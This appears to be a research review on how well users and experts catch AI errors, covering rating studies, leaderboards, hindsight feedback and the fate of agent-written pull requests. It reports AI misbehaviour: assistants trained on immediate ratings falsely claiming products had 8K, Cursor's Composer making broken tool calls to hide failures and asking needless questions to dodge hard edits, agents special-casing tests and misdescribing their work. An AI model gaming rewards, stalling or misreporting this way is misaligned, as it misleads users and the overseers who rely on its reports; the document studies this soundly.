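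Planted errors should resemble the ones the product makes, so saved wrong answers are better than mistakes a tester makes up. Oliveira and colleagues obtained errors easily in another way, by asking chatbots about things that don't exist. Gemini, Google's chatbot, described an "AI & Democracy Summit" held in Brussels in April 2025 and listed its outcomes. It cited credible pages about related topics, but none about the summit. A tester knows such an answer is wrong without researching it, but these questions cover only one kind of error.

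People who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the detection rate is best read as an upper limit for ordinary use. Small tests are also imprecise. With 20 errors of each kind, one person's score can easily be off by 20 percentage points. Adding raters only partly solves this, because they all see the same 20 errors.

### Experts who noticed errors but kept their scores

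In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 people with teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

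Participants disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

As with a thumbs-down, an objection here is more informative than the lack of one. If 20% of the AI's scores are wrong, a score has a 52% chance of being wrong when one participant objects to it, and still has a 13% chance when it passes without objection.

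Participants changed their own scores in only 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own. But participants had already scored the videos without the AI, so keeping their score was often the right response to a bad suggestion. They showed little sign of deferring to the AI, moving towards the false score in only about 11 of the 312 responses to planted errors. Most users see the AI's verdict before forming their own, which may make them easier to sway.

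The final scores therefore reflected few of the errors that participants had noticed. The researchers could measure detection only because they had separately asked participants whether they agreed with the AI. A company that logs only whether reviewers changed something would miss most of these objections.

The AI also caught an error that all 12 participants had missed. A biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and they had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. People with similar gaps in their knowledge miss the same errors, so a larger panel may be no better than a small one. If each person instead had an independent 44% chance of catching any error, a panel of 12 would miss fewer than one error in a thousand.

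The test was fairly easy for the participants in this respect, because the researchers had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. A single researcher also decided the correct scores, partly using the AI's comments.

### Comparing the crowd with experts

If planting errors is impractical, a company can ask specialists to judge a sample of the same answers and compare their verdicts with the users' ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the voting website of that name, describes an early example. The researchers took 160 random contests between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and a weaker model. They asked experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, to judge the answers again without knowing which model had written which. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

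The experts agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these contests, so two people could often agree without noticing the same things. The table compares the reported agreement with what we would expect if each rater had chosen at random but picked GPT-4-Turbo just as often. The expected figures are rough because they ignore ties.

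| Raters compared | Against Llama-2-13B: actual (expected) | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo: actual (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 73% (75%) | 74% (67%) |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 78% (73%) | 83% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% (79%) | 79% (76%) |

The crowd agreed with an expert no more often than chance in one of the four comparisons, and 5 to 12 points more often than chance in the other three. This is modest support for trusting individual votes. The ranking has better support, because the crowd and both experts clearly preferred GPT-4-Turbo to both rivals.

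The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B less strongly than the experts did, giving it 81% of their votes compared with 87% and 89% of the experts' votes. The researchers attributed most of the gap to crowd voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts may have done better more because they checked the answers than because they had special knowledge, since the questions ranged from poetry to programming and nobody matched them to the experts' fields.

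### What clinicians vote for

Several newer leaderboards accept votes only from specialists. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for clinicians, who enter their own questions and choose between answers from two models. American users have to log in through a doctors' network or give a national provider number, but the site doesn't verify credentials from other countries. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Most of those who gave their credentials were doctors, and 62% of users had at least five years of licensed experience.

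Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still have cared at least as much about accuracy, because if both answers to a question about treating a seizure are right, the choice has to depend on something else.

Some raters commented on errors that lay users could hardly detect. One clinician recognised a sign of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue and pointed out that one model had invented a different structure. Another noticed a reference that didn't seem to exist.

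Clinicians' votes were also related to presentation. The answers they preferred were about 15% longer than the others by median length. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and model strength, bold text and lists still predicted votes, but length did not. The adjustment moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third, although the overall ranking changed little.

MedArena has no gold labels, so it can't show how often clinicians preferred a wrong answer. Clinicians may be less able to judge answers to their own questions than their qualifications suggest, because they often ask about things they don't know. A cardiologist who asks about a rare skin disease is in much the same position as a patient. To measure how often clinicians notice errors, the site could include questions with known answers and sometimes show a wrong answer.

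Getting reliable labels for such a test is also hard. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had pairs of annotators independently judge 972 medical statements written by AI. They agreed only moderately on whether the statements were factual, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much more, at 0.76, on whether a given passage supported a statement.

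A company that needs gold labels may therefore do better to ask its experts whether a given source supports the claim, though the labels will then depend on how good the source is. The study argues that its comparisons between models are still reliable because each annotator judged every model's answer to a question. This accounts for some annotators being stricter than others, but not for errors that an annotator misses in every model's answers.

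### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Few people are better qualified to rate an AI's answer about a scientific paper than the person who wrote the paper. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience to write questions about three of their own papers. The scientists then read the AI's answers for the first time and talked through any problems they noticed. In the second half of the session, they reread the answers using a list of questions about particular kinds of error.

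The researchers had developed the list from 68 earlier answers. Their final scheme has 20 types of error in seven groups, including invented facts, omissions, misread questions and failure to connect several papers.

Without the list, all ten scientists noticed answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed answers that missed the main point. One had asked how diffractive optics are made and got an answer about what they do. He said nothing in it was wrong, "but it's not the question that was asked". A rater who didn't know the subject might have been satisfied with that answer.

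But only one of the ten scientists noticed false citation details without the list, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight did, according to the paper's summary table, although the text names only five. These details were among the easiest to check, but the scientists had been reading for scientific content.

The list always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers again. The paper also doesn't report how many answers contained each kind of error, so we can't calculate detection rates. The AI was Mixtral, a small and now old model, and current systems may invent fewer citations. Still, the result suggests that telling reviewers which errors to look for is an easy way to improve expert review. A company could measure the benefit by giving half of its reviewers a checklist in a planted-error test.

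Careful review also takes time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed the points that human and AI reviewers had made about 82 research papers. They spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, more than four hours each. Oliveira and colleagues replaced their detailed scoring forms with yes/no error reports because the forms had proved so demanding. Experts who quickly click thumbs up or down are unlikely to apply much of their expertise.

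### When experts disagree

Experts tend to agree more where there is something to verify. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two experts agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of the pairs. Agreement, measured on the same kind of scale as in the medical study, was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

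The scientists who assessed reviewers' comments agreed almost perfectly on whether a comment was correct, but only moderately on how significant it was. Their verdicts on correctness were very lopsided, though, which can make agreement look better than it is. If two scientists each marked a random 5% of comments as wrong, they would agree on 90.5% of the comments but rarely mark the same one as wrong. To find out whether experts detect the same errors, an analyst should look at the comments that at least one of them marked as wrong.

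As with ordinary users' votes, disagreement between experts matters less when their votes are averaged to rank models. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on research ideas written by AI. Where at least two people had judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Yet rankings recalculated from random halves of the researchers had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This consistency doesn't show that the preferred ideas would have worked, which nobody could have determined by reading them.

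The voting options also limit what experts can report. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on AI answers about scientific literature, and about 3% of those votes were "both bad". Without that option, a researcher who found serious errors in both answers would have had to choose one or call it a tie, and the site would have had no record of the errors. *SciArena* also removed bold text and bullet points from the answers to reduce the influence of formatting.

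### Which products have expert users

Most people who ask a general chatbot a medical or legal question are not doctors or lawyers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 583,043 requests from contributors to the data company Scale and identified the contributors' professions from their CVs. Healthcare professionals asked 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals asked less than 4% of the legal ones. Technology professionals asked 30% of the questions about technology and software. Scale's contributors are not a random sample of chatbot users, so these shares may differ for other products.

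Professionals also ask different questions. They asked about 24% of the questions on surgery and on severe psychiatric disorders, but less than 3% of those on sleep and fatigue. A developer that trusted only doctors' ratings would learn a fair amount about surgical questions and much less about the questions patients ask. Gu and colleagues also found that people in different professions preferred different models, even after controlling for topic. The study had no gold labels, so this doesn't show whose preferences tracked correctness better.

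Voters on an "expert" leaderboard may not be experts. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, compares models on "general" and "expert" prompts, and these labels describe the prompts. A difficult chemistry question can come from a chemist or from a student who has no idea what the answer is.

Products made for one profession, such as the medical assistants OpenEvidence and DoxGPT, are the most likely to have mainly expert users. Wu and colleagues couldn't include these two in MedArena because other software had no way to connect to them. Coding assistants are another likely case, though programmers often miss faulty code, and many people who now use these tools aren't programmers by profession.

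Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that knowledge of the task matters more than occupation. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs in several steps. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never programmed could be rated an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts, if they knew exactly which rules it had to follow.

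The model also judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic called a success "verified" if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The gap between occupations was smaller. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

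If the same pattern holds for spotting errors, a company could use raters with a working knowledge of the task instead of leading specialists. But the study didn't measure how well users detect errors, and part of the link it found between expertise and success comes from how it measured them. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and one sign of success was that the user said the work was fine. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards, so it couldn't check how often experts were right to approve it.

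## Collecting ratings after the outcome is known, as with AI agents

Most people who rate an AI answer at the end of a chat have to guess how useful it will be, while users who rate it in hindsight already know how things turned out. Hindsight ratings seem well suited to AI agents, which produce something the user can try out. But an agent's work can look fine and still be wrong, and much of what the user knows about it may come from the agent itself.

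### How an answer can distort its own rating

Suppose you want an 8K television, but none of the three sets in a shop is 8K. An honest chatbot tells you so, and you leave without buying anything. A dishonest one tells you that set A is 8K, so you order it and give the chatbot five stars before the set arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem mathematically. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

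immediate rating = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

hindsight rating = *U*(*s\**, *a*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *b*(*s*) is the probability you give it after reading the answer, *a* is the action you then take, and *U* is how well that action works out for you. The sum is over all possible states, and *s\** is the real one.

Say that buying a TV set with 8K is worth 1 to you, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the dishonest chatbot makes you 90% sure that set A has 8K, your immediate rating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The honest chatbot gets 0 because you buy nothing. Once you learn that set A lacks 8K, the dishonest chatbot gets −1 and the honest one still gets 0.

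To raise the rating you give after you know the outcome, a chatbot has to get you to do something that turns out well, whereas it can raise your immediate rating just by making you more optimistic.

### Training a shopping assistant on each kind of rating

Liang and colleagues tested this idea by training small language models to advise shoppers. In each task there were three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops, with a price and eight features each. The assistant could see all the details, but the shopper had to ask for them. The shopper then bought one product or none, and the researchers scored the result:

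- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1.
- Buying one that did scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two sets had 8K, at €800 and €1,000, buying the dearer one scored 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shoppers for training. It made their decisions and chose the better of two conversations in each of 10,000 comparisons. In the hindsight version, the simulated shopper also saw the outcome of the purchase before choosing.

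With immediate feedback, the shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real results got worse. The average score ended below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and results both improved, and the average score ended above zero. In one example where no product had 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said none did. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained assistants to recommend restaurants and courses.

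The shopping assistants were also given a general test of whether models make things up, on which higher scores are better. The average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight, so the benefit of hindsight was clearer than the harm from immediate feedback.

### The same assistants with real people

Since a language model's satisfaction ratings may not resemble a person's, Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. They assigned each person a requirement and one of two assistants to get information from, whose replies they had generated in advance. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices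 to calculate the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have thought the assistants were equally good, but their second ratings, given a moment later, differed by more than a point.

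Immediate ratings of the assistant trained on hindsight correlated with how well people's purchases turned out, but ratings of the other assistant showed no significant correlation. This is probably because people can forecast the outcome fairly well when the assistant describes the products truthfully. If so, a developer who finds that immediate ratings track correctness for one model can't assume the same for the next, especially if the next model's training rewards immediate satisfaction.

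The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the purchases were imaginary. It also made purchases easy to judge in hindsight, because each buyer had a single requirement and the researchers told them whether the product met it. Real buyers have to find out for themselves, which is easier for a television's resolution than for an air conditioner's efficiency.

Users who rate an answer after the outcome know what followed from their choice, but seldom what would have followed from a different one. People who didn't buy a set learned nothing new before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly told them that no set had 8K, they would leave the shop and never discover the mistake. Someone who paid €1,000 for a suitable set might not find out that there was one for €800 either.

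A developer can't wait for every customer's television to arrive before collecting a rating, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. They point out that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the shopper, so the assistant can't gain by making them worse. But training on a simulation that is often wrong would still teach the assistant to give bad advice. A table of product features is enough to determine how a purchase turns out, but nobody has such a table for most legal or medical advice.

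### Three ways to learn what an agent achieved

Suppose the owner of the online shop whose page crashed on products without reviews asks a coding agent to fix the page. The owner has three ways to learn how it went.

| Source of the outcome | What the owner learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at once | The page loads and the tests pass | The code may fail in cases that nobody tried |
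| Seen late | Nobody has had to repair or undo the change after three months | An error may have gone unnoticed |
| Reported by the agent | The agent says it found the cause and fixed it | The owner has only the agent's word for it |

The agent's report has the same weakness as the chatbot's claim about 8K, because it is part of the answer that the owner is rating. A rating based on the report is an immediate rating, even if the agent worked for six hours.

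### How Cursor trains Composer on users' responses

Cursor, whose completion model learns from accepts and rejects, also trains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that most training for such models takes place in simulated coding environments, which imitate the computer well, but that the person directing the agent is harder to imitate. Cursor therefore releases and retrains Composer in a cycle similar to the one for its completion model, and runs tests before each release to catch any decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

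Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a randomised test on users. The company reports that agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a starting rate of 80% of edits staying in the code would have risen to about 82%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say how long an edit had to stay to count.

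The first two figures measure users' reactions, which the training also rewards. Users may have sent fewer complaints partly because the agent was faster. Nobody outside Cursor has shown that more of the code was correct, although the company's tests before each release give some protection against a large decline.

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor initially threw out training examples with a broken tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results.

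In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.4, while a question earns 0. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but this reward encouraged Composer to ask whenever the work was hard. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

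Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the rewards come from real people trying to get things done. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In both examples, it didn't. Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and would not have found the problem by watching the reward alone.

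Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user once every few hours or less often. It expects feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because users will judge finished work. This is plausible for anything the user can try out. For example, the owner of the online shop can judge a working review page more easily than an edit to one file.

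But longer tasks also give users more to check and make each rating less specific. If an agent makes 50 decisions and gets each one right 99% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99^50). The user may not notice the mistake, and the developer couldn't tell from a thumbs-down for the whole task which decision was wrong.

### When passing tests is the visible outcome

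Programmers often judge an agent's work by running automated tests. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how reliable this is. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use without changes.

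Only a minority of the faults in the four passing attempts were errors in what the code did. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one failed to do the main job. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each attempt. Four cases are too few to show how common these faults are.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written pull requests to their projects. A pull request, or PR, is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, which a maintainer merges into the main version if they accept it. These pull requests were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each one.

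The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

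Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, so the 24 points overstate how often code that passes the tests is wrong. The agents also had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do better.

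Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them for one particular solution. In a small sample, METR found that the tests had rejected valid code in only one of 27 problems.

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem, which is called *special-casing* the tests. Suppose the shop has a test that gives the averaging function two reviews, of 4 and 5 stars, and expects 4.5. The agent could write a function that returns 4.5 for those two numbers and leave it broken for all other reviews. The owner would immediately see the test pass, which is a real outcome but not evidence that the function works.

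In the comments on *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the 2025 study, one reader called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "perhaps the most notorious" model for ignoring users' intentions and gaming rewards when writing code. The comment suggests that users had noticed this behaviour, but it isn't evidence of how common it was. METR's review looked for special-casing, which means writing code to pass particular tests instead of solving the general problem, and found none. However, METR had hidden the tests from the agent, which makes special-casing nearly impossible. People who use coding agents at work usually keep their tests in the project the agent is editing, where it can read them.

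A developer or buyer could also measure the problem by hiding some of the tests from the agent. If the code passes 95% of the tests the agent could see but only 70% of similar tests it couldn't, the agent has probably fitted its code to the visible ones. A user who ran only the visible tests would have rated the work too highly.

### When the agent describes its own work

Users of coding agents often read a summary instead of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier research which found that agents occasionally misdescribe the changes in their own pull requests. These errors matter if the user reads only the summary. Lang and colleagues showed that training on ratings from people who see only a log can teach an assistant to hide its failures.

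An agent's report can still make its work easier to check. If the agent says that all 40 tests passed and includes the command it ran, the user can confirm this by running the command again. A claim that the agent "improved error handling throughout" is much harder to confirm. Anyone using ratings as evidence should therefore record whether the user saw the result or only read about it.

### What it means when someone merges the code

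Merging an agent's pull request looks like a more careful rating than a thumbs-up, because the code becomes part of the project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent pull requests. Of the merged ones, 54.9% needed no revision, compared with 58.5% for human pull requests.

These figures are less impressive because the code wasn't always checked independently. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the submitter also merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests, though some people will have read the code without leaving a comment.

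Rejections are also hard to interpret. A manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that a rejection may reflect a project's way of working rather than a fault in the code, and that a merge may depend heavily on human corrections. In other work that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

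The meaning of a merge can also change within one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests. The number of new pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

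| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests had a human approval without any comment, both before and after. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully or may have rushed to get through a long queue. The company kept merging most of what developers submitted, so a buyer who looked only at the merge rate would have missed how much human checking had declined.

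The decline seems to have happened because there was more code than people had time to read, not because reviewers treated AI code more casually than human code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments after the mandate. AI reviewers may catch some of what humans now miss, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that they remove the difficulties of reviewing more code.

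Fewer human checks didn't lead to more visible failures. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

Growth in the number of changes can also make the share of reversals look low. Suppose a company undoes 2% of its changes two months after merging them, and the number of new changes doubles in the meantime. Reversals are then only about 1% of new changes, even though the code is no better.

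### What happens after the merge

Later repairs are closer to a hindsight rating, because somebody has had time to find out what was wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days. About 22.9% of agent pull requests were followed by a change to the same files that someone had labelled as a fix. Human annotators and an AI judge then checked whether each later change really repaired the earlier one, which lowered the figure to 4.5%. A company that counted every labelled fix to the same files as a complaint about the agent would have overstated the number of repairs about fivefold.

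Over the same period, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. These rates count only errors that someone found and repaired within a month, so they are a lower limit on how many changes were faulty. The agent that wrote the code also made the repair in 69.6% of cases, though a human may have noticed the fault and asked for the fix.

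The results for complete reversals are different. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that within 90 days projects had reverted 11.5% of pull requests from humans, compared with 6.1% from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

Kraishan's measure is rough. It searches for mentions of reverting in the messages on later changes to the file that the pull request altered most. It can therefore count the reversal of somebody else's work on that file, and miss a rewrite whose message doesn't mention reverting. The comparison also mixes projects, since at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from projects outside the group that supplied the human ones. Those projects may revert changes less often, regardless of who wrote them. The pull requests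 date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the same products today.

Studies that follow individual lines of code disagree as well. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects for a year. People and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but the rate of corrections was 46% higher for agent code. A company that measured only retention would have missed this difference. The correction burden also tended to be greater in projects that merged more code without review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no link between agent contributions and a higher risk of defects. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that the fixes sometimes introduced new bugs, often severe ones.

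Findings differ partly because researchers identify corrections in different ways. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared two methods of classifying why someone changed a line. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other, scoring 0.69 to 0.72 for agreement beyond chance. Rules based on keywords such as "fix" scored only 0.38. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result about corrections depended on which method they used. The study that found no extra defects also identified bug fixes by keywords.

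Statistical choices mattered too. Rahman and colleagues compared how soon people changed code from Devin and code from humans, using 22 versions of the analysis across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 versions found that Devin's code changed sooner. When they accounted for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change together, only three did, which is no more than would be expected by chance. One decision to reorganise a file can change a thousand lines, so counting it as a thousand bad ratings makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

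A company that collects late outcomes also has to decide how long to wait. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the repairs in the first 30 days happened within a week. Asking users again after a week would catch many of the faults that people find quickly, while they still remember the task. Finding faults that take longer to appear, such as security flaws, still requires expert review of a random sample.

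## What users do after they catch an error

When a user catches an AI system in a mistake, it affects the developer only if the user reacts, for example by giving a thumbs-down, checking the next answer or switching to a competitor. Psychologists studied such reactions well before chatbots, mostly using statistical forecasting models. They found that people often trust a machine until they see it fail, and can then judge it too harshly.

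### Seeing a forecasting model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies on people's choice between a human forecast and a better statistical one. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Each participant first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

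The model did better than people in all five studies. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task about students, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four studies that compared the groups, the drop was statistically significant even among people who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing a human's mistakes didn't significantly reduce bets on the human.

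The drop wasn't always large. In the biggest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster would be within five percentiles of the truth. Each forecast that close earned $1, so the actual rates in the last row come from the average bonuses.

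| What participants had seen | Expected the model to be close | Expected themselves to be close |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Seeing the model's results made people's expectations more realistic, though still far too high. They went wrong in comparing the model with themselves. People who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to be close more often than the human, but across the five studies, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. A product can therefore lose users because of real errors, even when the alternative they switch to makes more.

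### Trusting an algorithm that hasn't failed yet

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

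weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and then changed their guess to 152 would have moved 9/20, or 45%, of the way toward the advice. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the popularity of songs (37% and 21%) or whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% and 26%). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result for attraction, and the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

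People relied less on an algorithm when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. They point out that the people in the 2015 studies who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human.

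Later work supports the idea that people don't reject machines in general. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined a study that claimed people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. They found that people preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and preferred the AI when its record was better.

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which used data from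 over 119,000 people, also found that an AI's capability influences whether people accept it.

These reviews are about choosing between AI and people, so they don't measure how much harm one error does. They do suggest that errors could harm a developer more on personal questions, where people already tend to prefer a human.

Experiments with language models show similarly mixed results. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed an AI adviser's advice 83% of the time and another participant's advice 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the human adviser. But those participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and with that feedback people also quickly lost trust in a bad AI adviser.

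### How far one error should lower trust

Whether people overreact to an error depends on how much experience they have with the system. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 95% of the time, based on the equivalent of 20 past answers, 19 of them right. If the next answer is wrong, the count becomes 19 out of 21, or 90.5%, so the user's trust should fall by about 4.5 percentage points.

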